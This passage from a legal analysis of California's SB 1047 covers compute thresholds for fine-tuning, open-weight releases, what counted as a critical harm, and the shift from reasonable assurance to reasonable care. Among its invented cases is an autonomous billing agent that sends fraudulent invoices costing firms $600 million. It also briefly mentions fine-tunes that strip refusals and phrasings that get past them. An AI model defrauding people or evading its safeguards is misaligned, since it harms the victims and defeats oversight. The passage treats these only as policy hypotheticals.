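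The staff conceded that the leaked figure might be unreliable, but even a tenfold error would not change the point. A more serious weakness is that a change in behaviour can be harmless, such as a new tone or format. Teaching a model to design a pathogen would presumably take far more than 100 examples. But stopping it from refusing requests is a change in behaviour, and that matters a great deal if the model already has the dangerous knowledge.

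Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a developer needs about 14.4 per cent more training compute before an improvement in general ability is statistically detectable. They round this up to 15 per cent and propose it as the threshold between ordinary fine-tuning and disguised retraining. The bill's threshold was twice as high for a model trained with 10^26 operations. B could therefore have used between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to make A's model measurably more capable while A remained responsible for it. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

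The committee responded by letting a regulator update the thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated, but the cost floor added in August limited what an update could do. At $2 per H100-hour, lowering the compute threshold below 7 × 10^24 operations would have had no effect, because a smaller fine-tune would have cost too little to meet the floor. The regulator therefore could not have classified someone who removed a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars as a developer.

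### Models that might have had no developer

Pistillo and Villalobos see a loophole for models initially trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It closes if further training counts toward the main threshold, but only where one company does all the training. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and company B trains it with another 9 × 10^25. The finished model has passed the compute threshold, but neither company has done enough training to count as its developer. It could have been a covered model for which no one had a developer's duties. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that federal rules count fine-tuning toward the threshold whenever it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, whether in one run or several, which would include B's training.

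Successive fine-tunes of a covered model create a similar problem. According to Calvin, the August amendments made clear that a person has obligations only if they do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. This was because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. But if B adds 2 × 10^25 operations to A's covered model and C adds another 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the ceiling for a derivative, though neither B nor C reaches the threshold for a developer.

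Calvin and Zvi both expected courts to use common-law principles against companies that deliberately split a training run. The bill's own definitions provide a stronger legal basis, because a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". B and C would count as one developer if they had planned the split together, but not if C had merely found B's model online.

### What remained for open-weight developers

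The August changes described so far mainly protected people who fine-tune models. Another, which concerned those who publish weights, excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. In June, in a letter the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could be liable for downstream uses beyond their control and argued that liability should rest with whoever intended the harm.

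The amendment did not go that far. According to Calvin, A would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but could be if access to A's model materially helped. Zvi accepts the consequence that a company should not release a model's weights if it cannot do so with reasonable care. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) says the final bill was still likely to affect open-source models, despite its stated focus on the most powerful systems.

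The bill set the same standard for open and closed models, but a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and withdraw access, while one that publishes them has to finish its safety work before release. This would have made little difference for a model with no dangerous abilities. If a model did have them, its developer could hardly have relied on refusals that it knew a cheap fine-tune would remove, because the required tests had to consider that kind of modification. The bill could therefore have blocked some open-weight releases, although it did not ban them in general.

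### Governments, federal contractors and companies outside California

Only a "person" could be a developer, and the definition covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. A federal laboratory that trained its own model would have had no duties as a developer. The University of California, a public body, would probably also have been exempt, but a private university such as Stanford would not. A contractor that trained a model for a government would have been treated like any other developer.

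The exception for federal contracts applied only where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with the contract's terms, so extra cost or inconvenience would not have been enough. If a defence contract prohibited a company from disclosing its test methods, the company could have left them out of its published protocol, but it would still have needed the cybersecurity protections and the shutdown capability. The exception did not apply to the employee protections in section 22607 or to contracts with California or other states.

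The bill applied to the commercial release of a model even if a federal body had already developed or trained it. But a company that only sold a model trained entirely by a federal body might not have met the definition of a developer, because it had not performed the initial training.

No provision limits the bill to companies based in California, or to models trained or offered there. Gibson Dunn thought this left it open to challenge, because courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. The bill's only link to California is in its definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would seriously affect security, public health or safety "in the state". A court would probably have upheld the bill but required some connection with California, such as training, use or release there. That requirement would have made little difference to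 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in the state.

If a developer in Texas had challenged the bill, California would have found it easier to defend the duties tied to release than those that applied before training. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although the ban mostly affected farms in other states. A rule about models offered to Californians resembles that ban more closely than a rule about how a company prepares for a training run in Texas, before anyone in California can use the model. Leaving the state would have helped open-weight developers least because, as Zvi notes, a model cannot be open in Texas and closed in California.

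## What counted as a critical harm

Most of a developer's duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, aimed to prevent what the bill called a "critical harm". The bill listed four kinds of critical harm and three exclusions. A harm counted only if a covered model or a derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it, so even a deadly disaster involving a smaller model did not qualify.

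That condition created a small inconsistency with Section 22607, which protected employees who reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was not covered. By definition, a model that was not covered could not cause a critical harm. A court would presumably have read the section as referring to harms of the same kind, because otherwise the protection for reports about those models would have had no effect.

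### The four limbs

The weapons part of the definition covers mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It sets no minimum dollar amount of damage. Making such a weapon without ever using it would not have counted as a critical harm, although a developer would still have had to consider the risk.

The cyberattack provision covers mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from such attacks on critical infrastructure. The harm counts only if the model conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it, a phrase the bill does not define. Working code for breaking into a particular power company's control system would surely qualify. General advice about how such companies arrange their networks would not, and a list of likely weak points is harder to classify.

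"Critical infrastructure" means assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on physical security, economic security, public health or safety in California. The bill does not list industries. The state's power grid would clearly count, and a small-town clinic probably would not. An attack on the Texas grid would not count under this definition unless it also had serious effects in California.

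The autonomous-conduct category has the same casualty and damage thresholds, plus two conditions. First, the model must act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Second, its conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and must be conduct that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence count, along with soliciting or aiding them.

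Applying a mental state to software is awkward. On the most natural reading, the requirement limits which types of crime count, and the state would not have had to prove what the model intended. A developer could have argued for a stricter reading, under which the state would have had to show from the model's logs that the model was pursuing a criminal purpose. The limitation to the Penal Code also matters, because California punishes manipulation of securities prices under its Corporations Code.

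The last category is a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Courts usually limit a phrase like this to harms similar to the listed examples. It is therefore doubtful that a stock market crash would have counted, even if it cost far more than $500 million.

The bill does not specify how many people make "mass casualties", or whether the injured count. In ordinary usage "casualties" includes the injured, which would lower the threshold considerably. The $500 million alternative gives a rough idea of scale. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when weighing the costs and benefits of safety rules, and at that rate $500 million equals about 38 deaths. This suggests a threshold of dozens of deaths rather than thousands, though a court would not have had to follow this calculation.

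The exact number of deaths that counted as a critical harm would hardly have mattered to a developer testing whether its model could help someone make a contagious pathogen. It would have mattered more for, say, an agent that controlled medical equipment and might kill 15 people before anyone noticed.

The bill doesn't define "damage" either. After a cyberattack, much of the cost may be lost revenue, staff overtime and losses to customers, and it is unclear which of these would count toward the $500 million.

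### How the autonomous-conduct limb changed

The Legislature rewrote this limb more than any other.

| Version | What the model had to do | What had to result |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Autonomously do something that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | At least $500 million of damage |
| June 5 | The same, but imagining a human "with the necessary mental state" | At least $500 million of damage, with bodily harm to a person, or theft of or harm to property |
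| June 18 (committee amendments) | Autonomously do something that would be a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it with the requisite mental state | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
| September 3 (enrolled) | With limited human oversight, do something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or solicit or aid one | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, with death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss |

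The bill's April wording covered any violation of the Penal Code, however minor, if the damage was large enough. The June 5 text added a required mental state and the types of injury. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the crimes to "serious" and "violent" felonies, which are fixed lists in California law that include murder, arson and robbery but not ordinary fraud. An AI agent that defrauded companies of $2 billion would apparently have fallen outside this part of the definition.

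The final text restored fraud to the definition. It also replaced "autonomously" with the looser test of limited oversight. A developer might have disputed that a model acted autonomously whenever a human had set its goal. The new wording came in one of the amendments that followed the committee's. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the last of these to August 22. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still describes this part of the definition as covering a model that "autonomously engages in conduct that would be criminal", which is closer to the April version.

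The June amendments added mass casualties to the cyberattack category as well. Under the April text, a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but did just $50 million of damage could have qualified only under the catch-all provision.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The central term in the bill's April text was "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if it could help someone cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. "Critical harm" was only a label for the listed harms. A model could have a hazardous capability even if it was unused and the capability would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

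The committee's staff noticed that the bill switched between the two terms, and they rewrote it around the harms. They also objected to the comparison with a world without the model. Under that comparison, they said, the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The example doesn't fit the text very well, since a stabbing spree would be unlikely to cause $500 million of damage, but the same logic could have excused much larger harms. Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had intended the comparison to cover information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced it with an exclusion limited to information.

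A developer can test a model directly for a hazardous capability, but whether harm results also depends on the model's safeguards, who can use it, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refused to. Under the April text, it would have had a hazardous capability, so its developer could not have claimed the limited duty exemption from most of the bill's requirements, although good safeguards might still have allowed a release. The final text had no such exemption and required the developer to consider how likely the model was to cause or materially enable an actual disaster.

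### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covers harms from information that was already "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The committee's June version had excluded harms from any information "otherwise publicly accessible", wording that the committee's staff admitted was imperfect. They feared that it would in effect give advanced AI the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They also noted that online information might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

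The final text partly addresses the second problem. A developer could not have defended its model on the grounds that a competitor's covered model gave the same answer, so one dangerous release would not have excused later ones. But an answer available from a model below the thresholds would have counted as public, and a covered model's output might have counted too once someone posted it on a web page. The Section 230 concern remained, though the new wording narrowed the protection.

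The "ordinary person" test addressed another problem. Under the June wording, a developer could have claimed the exclusion for almost any answer, because models learn much of their science from published work. Calvin explained that information should not count as public if only people with highly specialized skills could get it. His example was the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to assemble and release a bioweapon, which would be a critical harm.

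The bill's text supports this less clearly than Calvin suggests. A developer could have argued that every fact in the answer was "accessible" because an ordinary person can download a virology paper, even if they would never find the right twenty papers or see how they fit together. The better reply is that the exclusion refers to the information the model outputs, which in his example is a finished plan that no public source contains.

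The test could also have denied developers this exclusion for information that any graduate student could find in a library, because such information may be out of an ordinary person's reach. That might seem unfair, but developers would have kept another defence. If the attacker was a graduate student who could easily have found the material, the model probably would not have materially enabled the attack.

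The second exclusion applies when someone has combined a covered model with other software and the model did not materially add to that software's ability to do harm. For example, an attacker might build a hacking tool around a small specialized model and use a covered model only to translate the menus, which doesn't make the tool any better at breaking into computers.

The third exclusion, added by the August amendment already described, covered harms that the developer's actions with the model had not caused or materially enabled. Those actions included "storage", which matters for companies that keep their weights private. If thieves copied a model from a badly protected server and used it in an attack, the harm could still have been traceable to how the developer stored it.

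### What "materially enabled" added

If the bill had covered only harms that a model "caused", developers would have had an obvious defence. When a criminal deliberately misuses a product, courts sometimes treat the criminal's decision as the cause of the harm and do not hold the manufacturer responsible. "Enabled" brings in help given to someone else. The July 3 version used "cause or enable", according to Foley (2024), and on a literal reading this could have included trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's notes. "Materially" came in with the August amendments and requires help that made a real difference, though the bill doesn't define how much. (The drafters missed a few places. The protocol's testing procedure still refers to "causing or enabling" a critical harm.)

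The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without that act. This test can be stricter than asking whether the model materially helped. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of building a working weapon alone and a 15 per cent chance with a model's advice. If the group succeeds, the probability that the advice made the difference is one in three. That is too low in a civil case, where the state must show that but-for causation is more likely than not. Yet it is hard to call the advice immaterial when it raises the chance of success by half. If the group's chance alone had been 5 per cent, the probability would be two in three, and the model would meet both tests.

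The but-for test also works badly when several models could have given the same help. An attacker who used one company's model could have used another's, so strictly speaking neither model was necessary for the harm. California courts would probably have avoided this result, because they generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A cautious developer deciding whether to release a model would have assumed the broader test.

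### Four invented cases

Suppose a model finds twenty scattered virology papers, works out how to combine their methods, and gives an untrained user a plan that works. The user releases a virus, and thousands of people fall seriously ill. This would be a critical harm under the weapons part of the definition, because the user could not have found the plan elsewhere or carried out the attack without it. The attack would probably not count if the user were an experienced virologist who already had a plan and used the model only to tidy up an equipment list.

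In the second case, an attacker follows a model's step-by-step instructions and shuts down a large California hospital network, causing $300 million of damage. The network is probably critical infrastructure, but the damage is $200 million below the $500 million threshold. The catch-all probably wouldn't cover the attack, because a court would hesitate to use it to get around a figure the Legislature had chosen. The attack could still qualify if delayed treatment killed or injured enough patients. It could also qualify as part of a "series of cyberattacks" if the same attacker did another $250 million of damage to a second network. Even if it didn't qualify, the attack would have been a serious warning to the developer, since a model that can help an attacker do $300 million of damage to one network can probably help do more to a larger one.

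The third case is an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools, which a company leaves to run its billing with little supervision. The agent discovers that fake invoices bring in money and sends them to 4,000 firms, which pay an average of $150,000 each, for a total loss of $600 million. This is probably a critical harm, because obtaining money by false pretences is a Penal Code crime that requires intent, and the autonomous-conduct provision doesn't require the losses to come from a single victim or incident. The provision also expressly mentions property loss, which weakens a developer's possible objection that stolen money is not "damage".

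If a human fraudster had directed the agent at every step, the same $600 million loss would have fallen outside that part of the definition. The cyberattack provision wouldn't have covered fake invoices sent to ordinary firms, and it is doubtful whether the catch-all would have covered a purely financial loss. This is an odd result, although existing criminal law already covers human fraudsters.

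Suppose a terrorist group uses a model's help to build a device that spreads radioactive material across a California port. Nobody is hurt, so the weapons provision does not apply. The cleanup costs $2 billion, however, and the catch-all provision very probably does apply, because a radiological attack on a port closely resembles the listed harms and the cost is four times the threshold for cyberattacks.

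### Was the definition too vague?

In June the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to the bill's "various vague and impractical" requirements without singling out the definition of critical harm. Kilpatrick later called that definition "expansive". The committee's staff thought the requirements were not onerous and that the bill would prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases, involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

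The staff were right about the scale of the harms, but the boundaries of the definition were unclear. They acknowledged that the bill's terminology needed more work, and the final text still set no number for mass casualties and left the fourth category of harm open-ended. The Government Operations Agency could not have settled these questions with binding rules, so the courts would have had to decide what the words meant.

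California's SB 53 sets the threshold for its equivalent term, "catastrophic risk," at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the law covers expert-level help with the same four types of weapon, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It also replaces the ordinary-person test with an exclusion for information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere.

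## The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The definition of critical harm determined which disasters a developer had to guard against, and a separate standard set how much the developer had to do to prevent them. Until August 2024, the developer's safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against these disasters. The enrolled bill required "reasonable care" instead.

The change shifted the standard's focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Suppose a city asks an engineer for reasonable assurance that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries. She needs good grounds for believing that it will, and if nobody understands the soil well enough, she can't give the assurance however carefully she works. If the city asks only for reasonable care, she has to survey the soil and do the calculations as a competent engineer would. Usually she would do the same work either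 way. The difference matters when the best available methods still leave serious doubt, as they did in AI. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) called AI safety an unsolved technical problem.

### Where the words stood

The April 16 text required the safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either no model with a hazardous capability would result or the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The tests named in the protocol had to meet a differently worded standard, which the June 5 text replaced with "reasonable assurance". The committee's amendments later that month tied both requirements to unreasonable risk.

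| Provision | April 16 | June 18 (committee amendments) | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol as a whole | "reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or of sufficient safeguards | "reasonable assurance" that no model will pose an unreasonable risk | Measures that would meet a duty of "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Testing | Tests and results that "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Tests and results that give "reasonable assurance" of no unreasonable risk | A procedure that takes "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk |
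| Safeguards before release | "reasonable safeguards" | "reasonable safeguards" | "reasonable care" to implement "appropriate safeguards" |
| Outside guidance | "implement" | "consider" | "consider" |

The bill never defined reasonable assurance except to say, in the June text, that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors also give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material error, a level of assurance their professional standards describe as high but not absolute. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. A court might well have looked to these uses, which suggest a demanding standard.

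Calvin explained the August change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that not all harms can be foreseen. It was also awkward to require assurance in a protocol written before training, because the model did not yet exist. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained about the limited duty exemption, saying developers could not rule out hazardous capabilities in a model they had not trained. The committee then removed the exemption, but the protocol still raised a milder form of the same problem.

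### How courts judge reasonable care

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. California's general rule, as restated in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay on the website Hyperdimensional, contrasts this standard with fault-free liability, under which defendants pay for certain kinds of harm no matter how careful they were.

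A court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's position, with the knowledge available at the time. It can find a well-meaning defendant careless, but it needs more than a bad outcome to do so. Defendants with special expertise have to use it, so a court would have compared an AI company with a careful AI company rather than with a careful member of the public.

Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Say an extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The expected saving is $30 million, so skipping the month looks careless. If the month only cuts the chance to 0.4 per cent, the saving is $10 million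 and the developer can reasonably skip it. The formula shows why harms as large as those the bill covered would have called for a lot of care even when unlikely, although juries don't do this calculation and nobody can measure such probabilities precisely for a new model.

As the party suing under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had more likely than not been careless. The August change did not shift this burden. Under the earlier standard, Weil notes, the Attorney General would likewise have had to prove that a protocol failed to provide reasonable assurance. Zvi writes of the final standard that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". This is true of developers, who would not have had to convince a regulator before release, but not of the Attorney General.

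Other companies' practices are evidence of reasonable care but do not decide the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned the crews about. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. California's standard jury instructions also allow jurors to consider custom, but following it does not excuse unreasonable conduct.

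### The four factors

The enrolled bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models
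- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

The first two factors, quality and faithfulness, were both needed because a developer could otherwise have protected itself by promising very little and keeping to it, or by publishing an impressive document and ignoring it. For example, a company might promise four weeks of testing for help with biological weapons, then cut this to one week to meet a launch date. The second factor would count against the company even if one week was normal in the industry.

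The comparison with other developers is the bill's version of industry custom. Published protocols would have made that comparison easier, though redactions would have hidden some of the detail. But only a handful of companies train models at this scale, so a protocol might have been "comparable" only because three or four competitors had made the same omission. A company whose model was clearly ahead of the rest would also have had no equals to compare itself with. Because the factors were not conclusive, a court could have followed *The T.J. Hooper* and found the whole industry careless.

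The list does not mention the cost of a precaution or the benefits of a model, but it does not exclude them, and a court applying ordinary negligence principles would have considered both.

### What made a risk unreasonable

Because the bill does not define "unreasonable risk," a court would probably have turned to negligence law, where a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the benefits of the conduct that creates it, given the available precautions. No fixed probability therefore makes a risk unreasonable. A one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people means 100 expected deaths, which few people would accept for a slightly better chatbot. The same chance of $500 million in damage means an expected loss of $50,000. A very small risk can thus be unreasonable, although the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described the bill as aimed at models that pose a "significant risk"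 of catastrophe.

A court would probably have let a developer weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, though this is less certain. "Unreasonable" is hard to apply without asking what is gained by taking the risk, and the bill's own findings mention advances in medicine and wildfire prevention. The Attorney General could have argued, however, that the ban on release refers only to the risk. Even if a court had considered the benefits, they would have had to be very large to justify even a modest chance of mass casualties.

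A duty to avoid unreasonable risk is much narrower than a duty to prevent all harm. Any very capable model might conceivably help someone cause serious harm, so a developer that had to rule this out could never release one. The bill required developers to assess, in a signed statement to the Attorney General, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm, so the Legislature plainly expected some risk to remain.

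In another respect the duty was broader than ordinary negligence, under which nobody can sue until someone has been hurt. A developer that released a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing mass casualties would have broken the law on the day of release, even if the model never harmed anyone. On a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier accepted a description of the bill as a kind of statutory negligence regime that the state could enforce even if no specific harm had occurred.

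### Best practice and official guidance

The April version of the bill would have required developers to "implement" all relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the proposed Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practices, including the testing procedures of companies with comparable models. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with a duty to "consider" guidance. The enrolled text kept the duty to "consider" guidance and extended it to best practices, which the June version had dropped. It also named the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, and the Government Operations Agency as sources of guidance.

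The change from "implement" to "consider" gave developers more freedom, and it came two months before the better-known change to reasonable care. The April text would have required a company to run a recommended test even if it thought the test was useless. Under the enrolled text, the company could have read the recommendation, chosen a test that suited its model better and recorded why. Ignoring the recommendation would still have breached the duty to consider it, and the Attorney General could have used a poor reason for rejecting it as evidence of carelessness.

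Developers would have had little federal guidance to consider at first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide to managing the misuse of powerful models was still a draft in early 2025. In June 2025 the federal government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a court would presumably have treated the center as the institute named in the bill.

### A harm that nobody foresaw

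In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a covered model with the best methods available. Outside specialists fine-tune it, give it hacking tools and spend weeks trying to get it to break into simulated power grids, without success. The company follows its protocol exactly and releases the model. Eight months later, an attacker uses the model to discover a kind of attack that nobody had suggested was possible. The attack breaks into control equipment that experts had thought secure and does $700 million of damage to California's grid.

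Under the June text, the Attorney General would have argued that the protocol never provided reasonable assurance, because its tests could detect only known kinds of attack. The developer would have replied that the bill did not require certainty and that its tests gave as much assurance as anyone could have had. Weil, writing about the April version, thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to prove a failure of assurance where nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy. The developer would therefore probably have won, but it would have had to answer the argument that if the best tests could not justify confidence in the model, perhaps it should not have trained or released it.

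Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have had to identify what a careful developer would have done differently. All four factors favour this company. The state could still have argued that a careful developer would have held the model back, and that argument would have been fairly strong if the company's own staff had warned about gaps in the tests. None had, so the company would very probably have won.

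The result could change if the harm were only partly unforeseen. Courts generally do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how a harm came about, as long as it could have foreseen harm of that general kind. If the attacker had merely found a new phrasing that got past the model's refusals, the developer could hardly have claimed surprise, because users have found such phrasings for one model after another. A court would then have asked what other protections the developer had, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts.

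The April version of SB 1047 treated a risk as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as NIST, had identified it by the time of release. This rule applied only to the limited duty exemption and disappeared along with it. Under the enrolled bill, a competitor's published warning would have been strong evidence that a risk was foreseeable, but not conclusive.

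Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro Law, thinks the developer in a case like this should pay anyway. He favours strict liability, or liability without fault, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. He argues that a company liable only for proven carelessness will focus on the precautions it must be seen to take, while a company liable for all the harm will look for better ones. He answers the objection that this would discourage innovation by saying that a model whose benefits exceed its harms should still be profitable. That answer is incomplete, because the developer would bear the cost of the harm while its customers and the public would enjoy much of the benefit. Still, he identifies a gap in both versions of SB 1047, since neither would have reliably made a careful developer pay for a disaster that nobody could have predicted.

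### How much the change mattered

Consumer Watchdog says the new standard was among the amendments that loosened legal liability, but it thought the bill's framework was still intact. Calvin describes the change as a clarification that put the focus on testing and reducing risk. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, so the bill mostly spelled out what that care involves for frontier models.

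The history of the four factors supports Calvin. The April text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for cases about developers' duties, and to consider five matters that closely resemble the later factors. These included how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers and whether the developer had complied with it. The drafters evidently expected juries to judge a developer largely by its conduct even when the standard was still reasonable assurance.

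But the standard did drop for models that nobody understood well enough to judge. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have won by showing that the protocol gave no good grounds for confidence, so ignorance about a model would have hurt the developer's case. The enrolled bill kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with no exception for developers that had taken reasonable care. To use the ban, however, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk existed, which would have been harder if nobody understood the model well. For most models, which a developer could test reasonably well, the two standards would have required much the same work.

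The view that SB 1047 only restated tort law is more convincing for its reasonable-care standard than for the specific duties it imposed. Negligence law does not require a company to write a safety protocol, publish it or hire an auditor. Tort law is also unsettled on how far an AI developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom a user deliberately harms. SB 1047 would have created such a duty in cases brought by the Attorney General. Choi (2024), in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*, saw the reasonable-care clause as a step towards holding the people who build AI systems liable for negligence, but added that courts could allow such claims without legislation.

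The enrolled bill left existing rights to sue untouched, so victims could still have brought their own negligence claims. The bill might also have made those claims easier to prove. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a law and causes the kind of injury that the law was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it acted as a careful person trying to obey the law would have. A victim who could trace an attack to a developer's failure to run a test that the bill required might have used this presumption.

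California has since changed its liability law for AI more directly. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Newsom approved that October, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The threat of negligence suits encourages companies to invest in testing and continuous monitoring, according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The law sets no new standard of care, and defendants can still argue that they were careful or that the harm was unforeseeable. If victims of the imagined attack on the grid sued today, the developer could raise much the same defenses as it would have against the Attorney General under SB 1047.

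## The written safety and security protocol

Three of the four factors for judging reasonable care concern the safety and security protocol, which the developer would have had to write, adopt and publish before training began. The developer would also have needed working cybersecurity by then. Security matters during training because training runs save copies of the weights as they go, and a nearly finished copy is valuable enough to steal.

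### Protecting the weights

SB 1047 would have required developers to use "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification. An administrative protection might be a background check for anyone who handles the weights, a physical one a guarded server room, and a technical one a limit on how fast data can leave the servers. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. Copying it over an outside connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take about seven and a half days, which gives staff some time to notice a theft.

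The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from an "advanced persistent threat". The bill defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine several kinds of attack, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Such an adversary typically aims to get into an organization's computer systems and stay there, so that it can extract information or disrupt important work, immediately or later. Government-backed hacking groups are the usual example.

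Both June versions of the bill omitted the word "reasonable" from this duty, which made it easier to argue that any successful theft proved the developer had violated the duty. Under the enrolled text, a company that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service could have answered that it had taken sensible precautions. The required strength of those precautions depended on how dangerous the model was, which nobody knows before training. A developer would have had to start from a forecast and tighten security if early tests went worse than expected. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the bill left the methods to the developer.

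The duty would have covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. An open-weight developer would not have breached the duty when others modified the published copies, but it would have had to protect the weights until release.

### The nine elements

The bill calls for a "written and separate" protocol but doesn't explain "separate". The word probably means a standalone document, so a developer could not have relied on a collection of internal policies instead. It could also mean a new protocol for each model, but the definition uses the plural "covered models", so one company-wide document would probably have been enough. The definition also requires the protocol to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the models, or giving outsiders access to them, so a statement of aims would not have qualified.

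Section 22603 lists nine things the protocol must do. One is to set out protections and procedures that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the developer carried them out successfully. This requirement covers only the written plan, so a developer that wrote a good plan but followed it carelessly would have met it while violating other requirements.

The protocol must also state its requirements objectively, and specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer has followed them. A promise to test thoroughly for biological risks fails this standard because two honest readers could disagree about whether the company kept it. A promise that three outside virologists will each spend 40 hours with the model meets it, even if 40 hours is far too few, because the adequacy of the testing falls under the duty of care.

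Under the testing procedure, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or any derivative, posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure could have taken safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a company could have tested the model with its refusals in place, as customers would use it. But the protocol would also have had to describe in detail how the testing dealt with post-training modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer would therefore have needed at least some tests, or a very good argument, covering the model with its refusals removed.

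The protocol must also explain how the tests address the possibility that a model could be used to build or alter other models. For example, a model that gives no dangerous answers itself might still write the training code and generate the data for a second model that gives them.

Two elements nearly duplicate each other. One covers how the developer will fulfil its obligations under the whole chapter, and the other covers how it will implement the safeguards and requirements in section 22603. The first is slightly wider because the chapter includes the employee protections in section 22607. The remaining two elements are the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol.

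The June 5 text had also required the protocol to meet any further criteria the Frontier Model Division set in guidance. Under the final text, developers only had to consider the Government Operations Agency's guidance, which could include "more specific components" of the duties in section 22603.

### What two entries might have looked like

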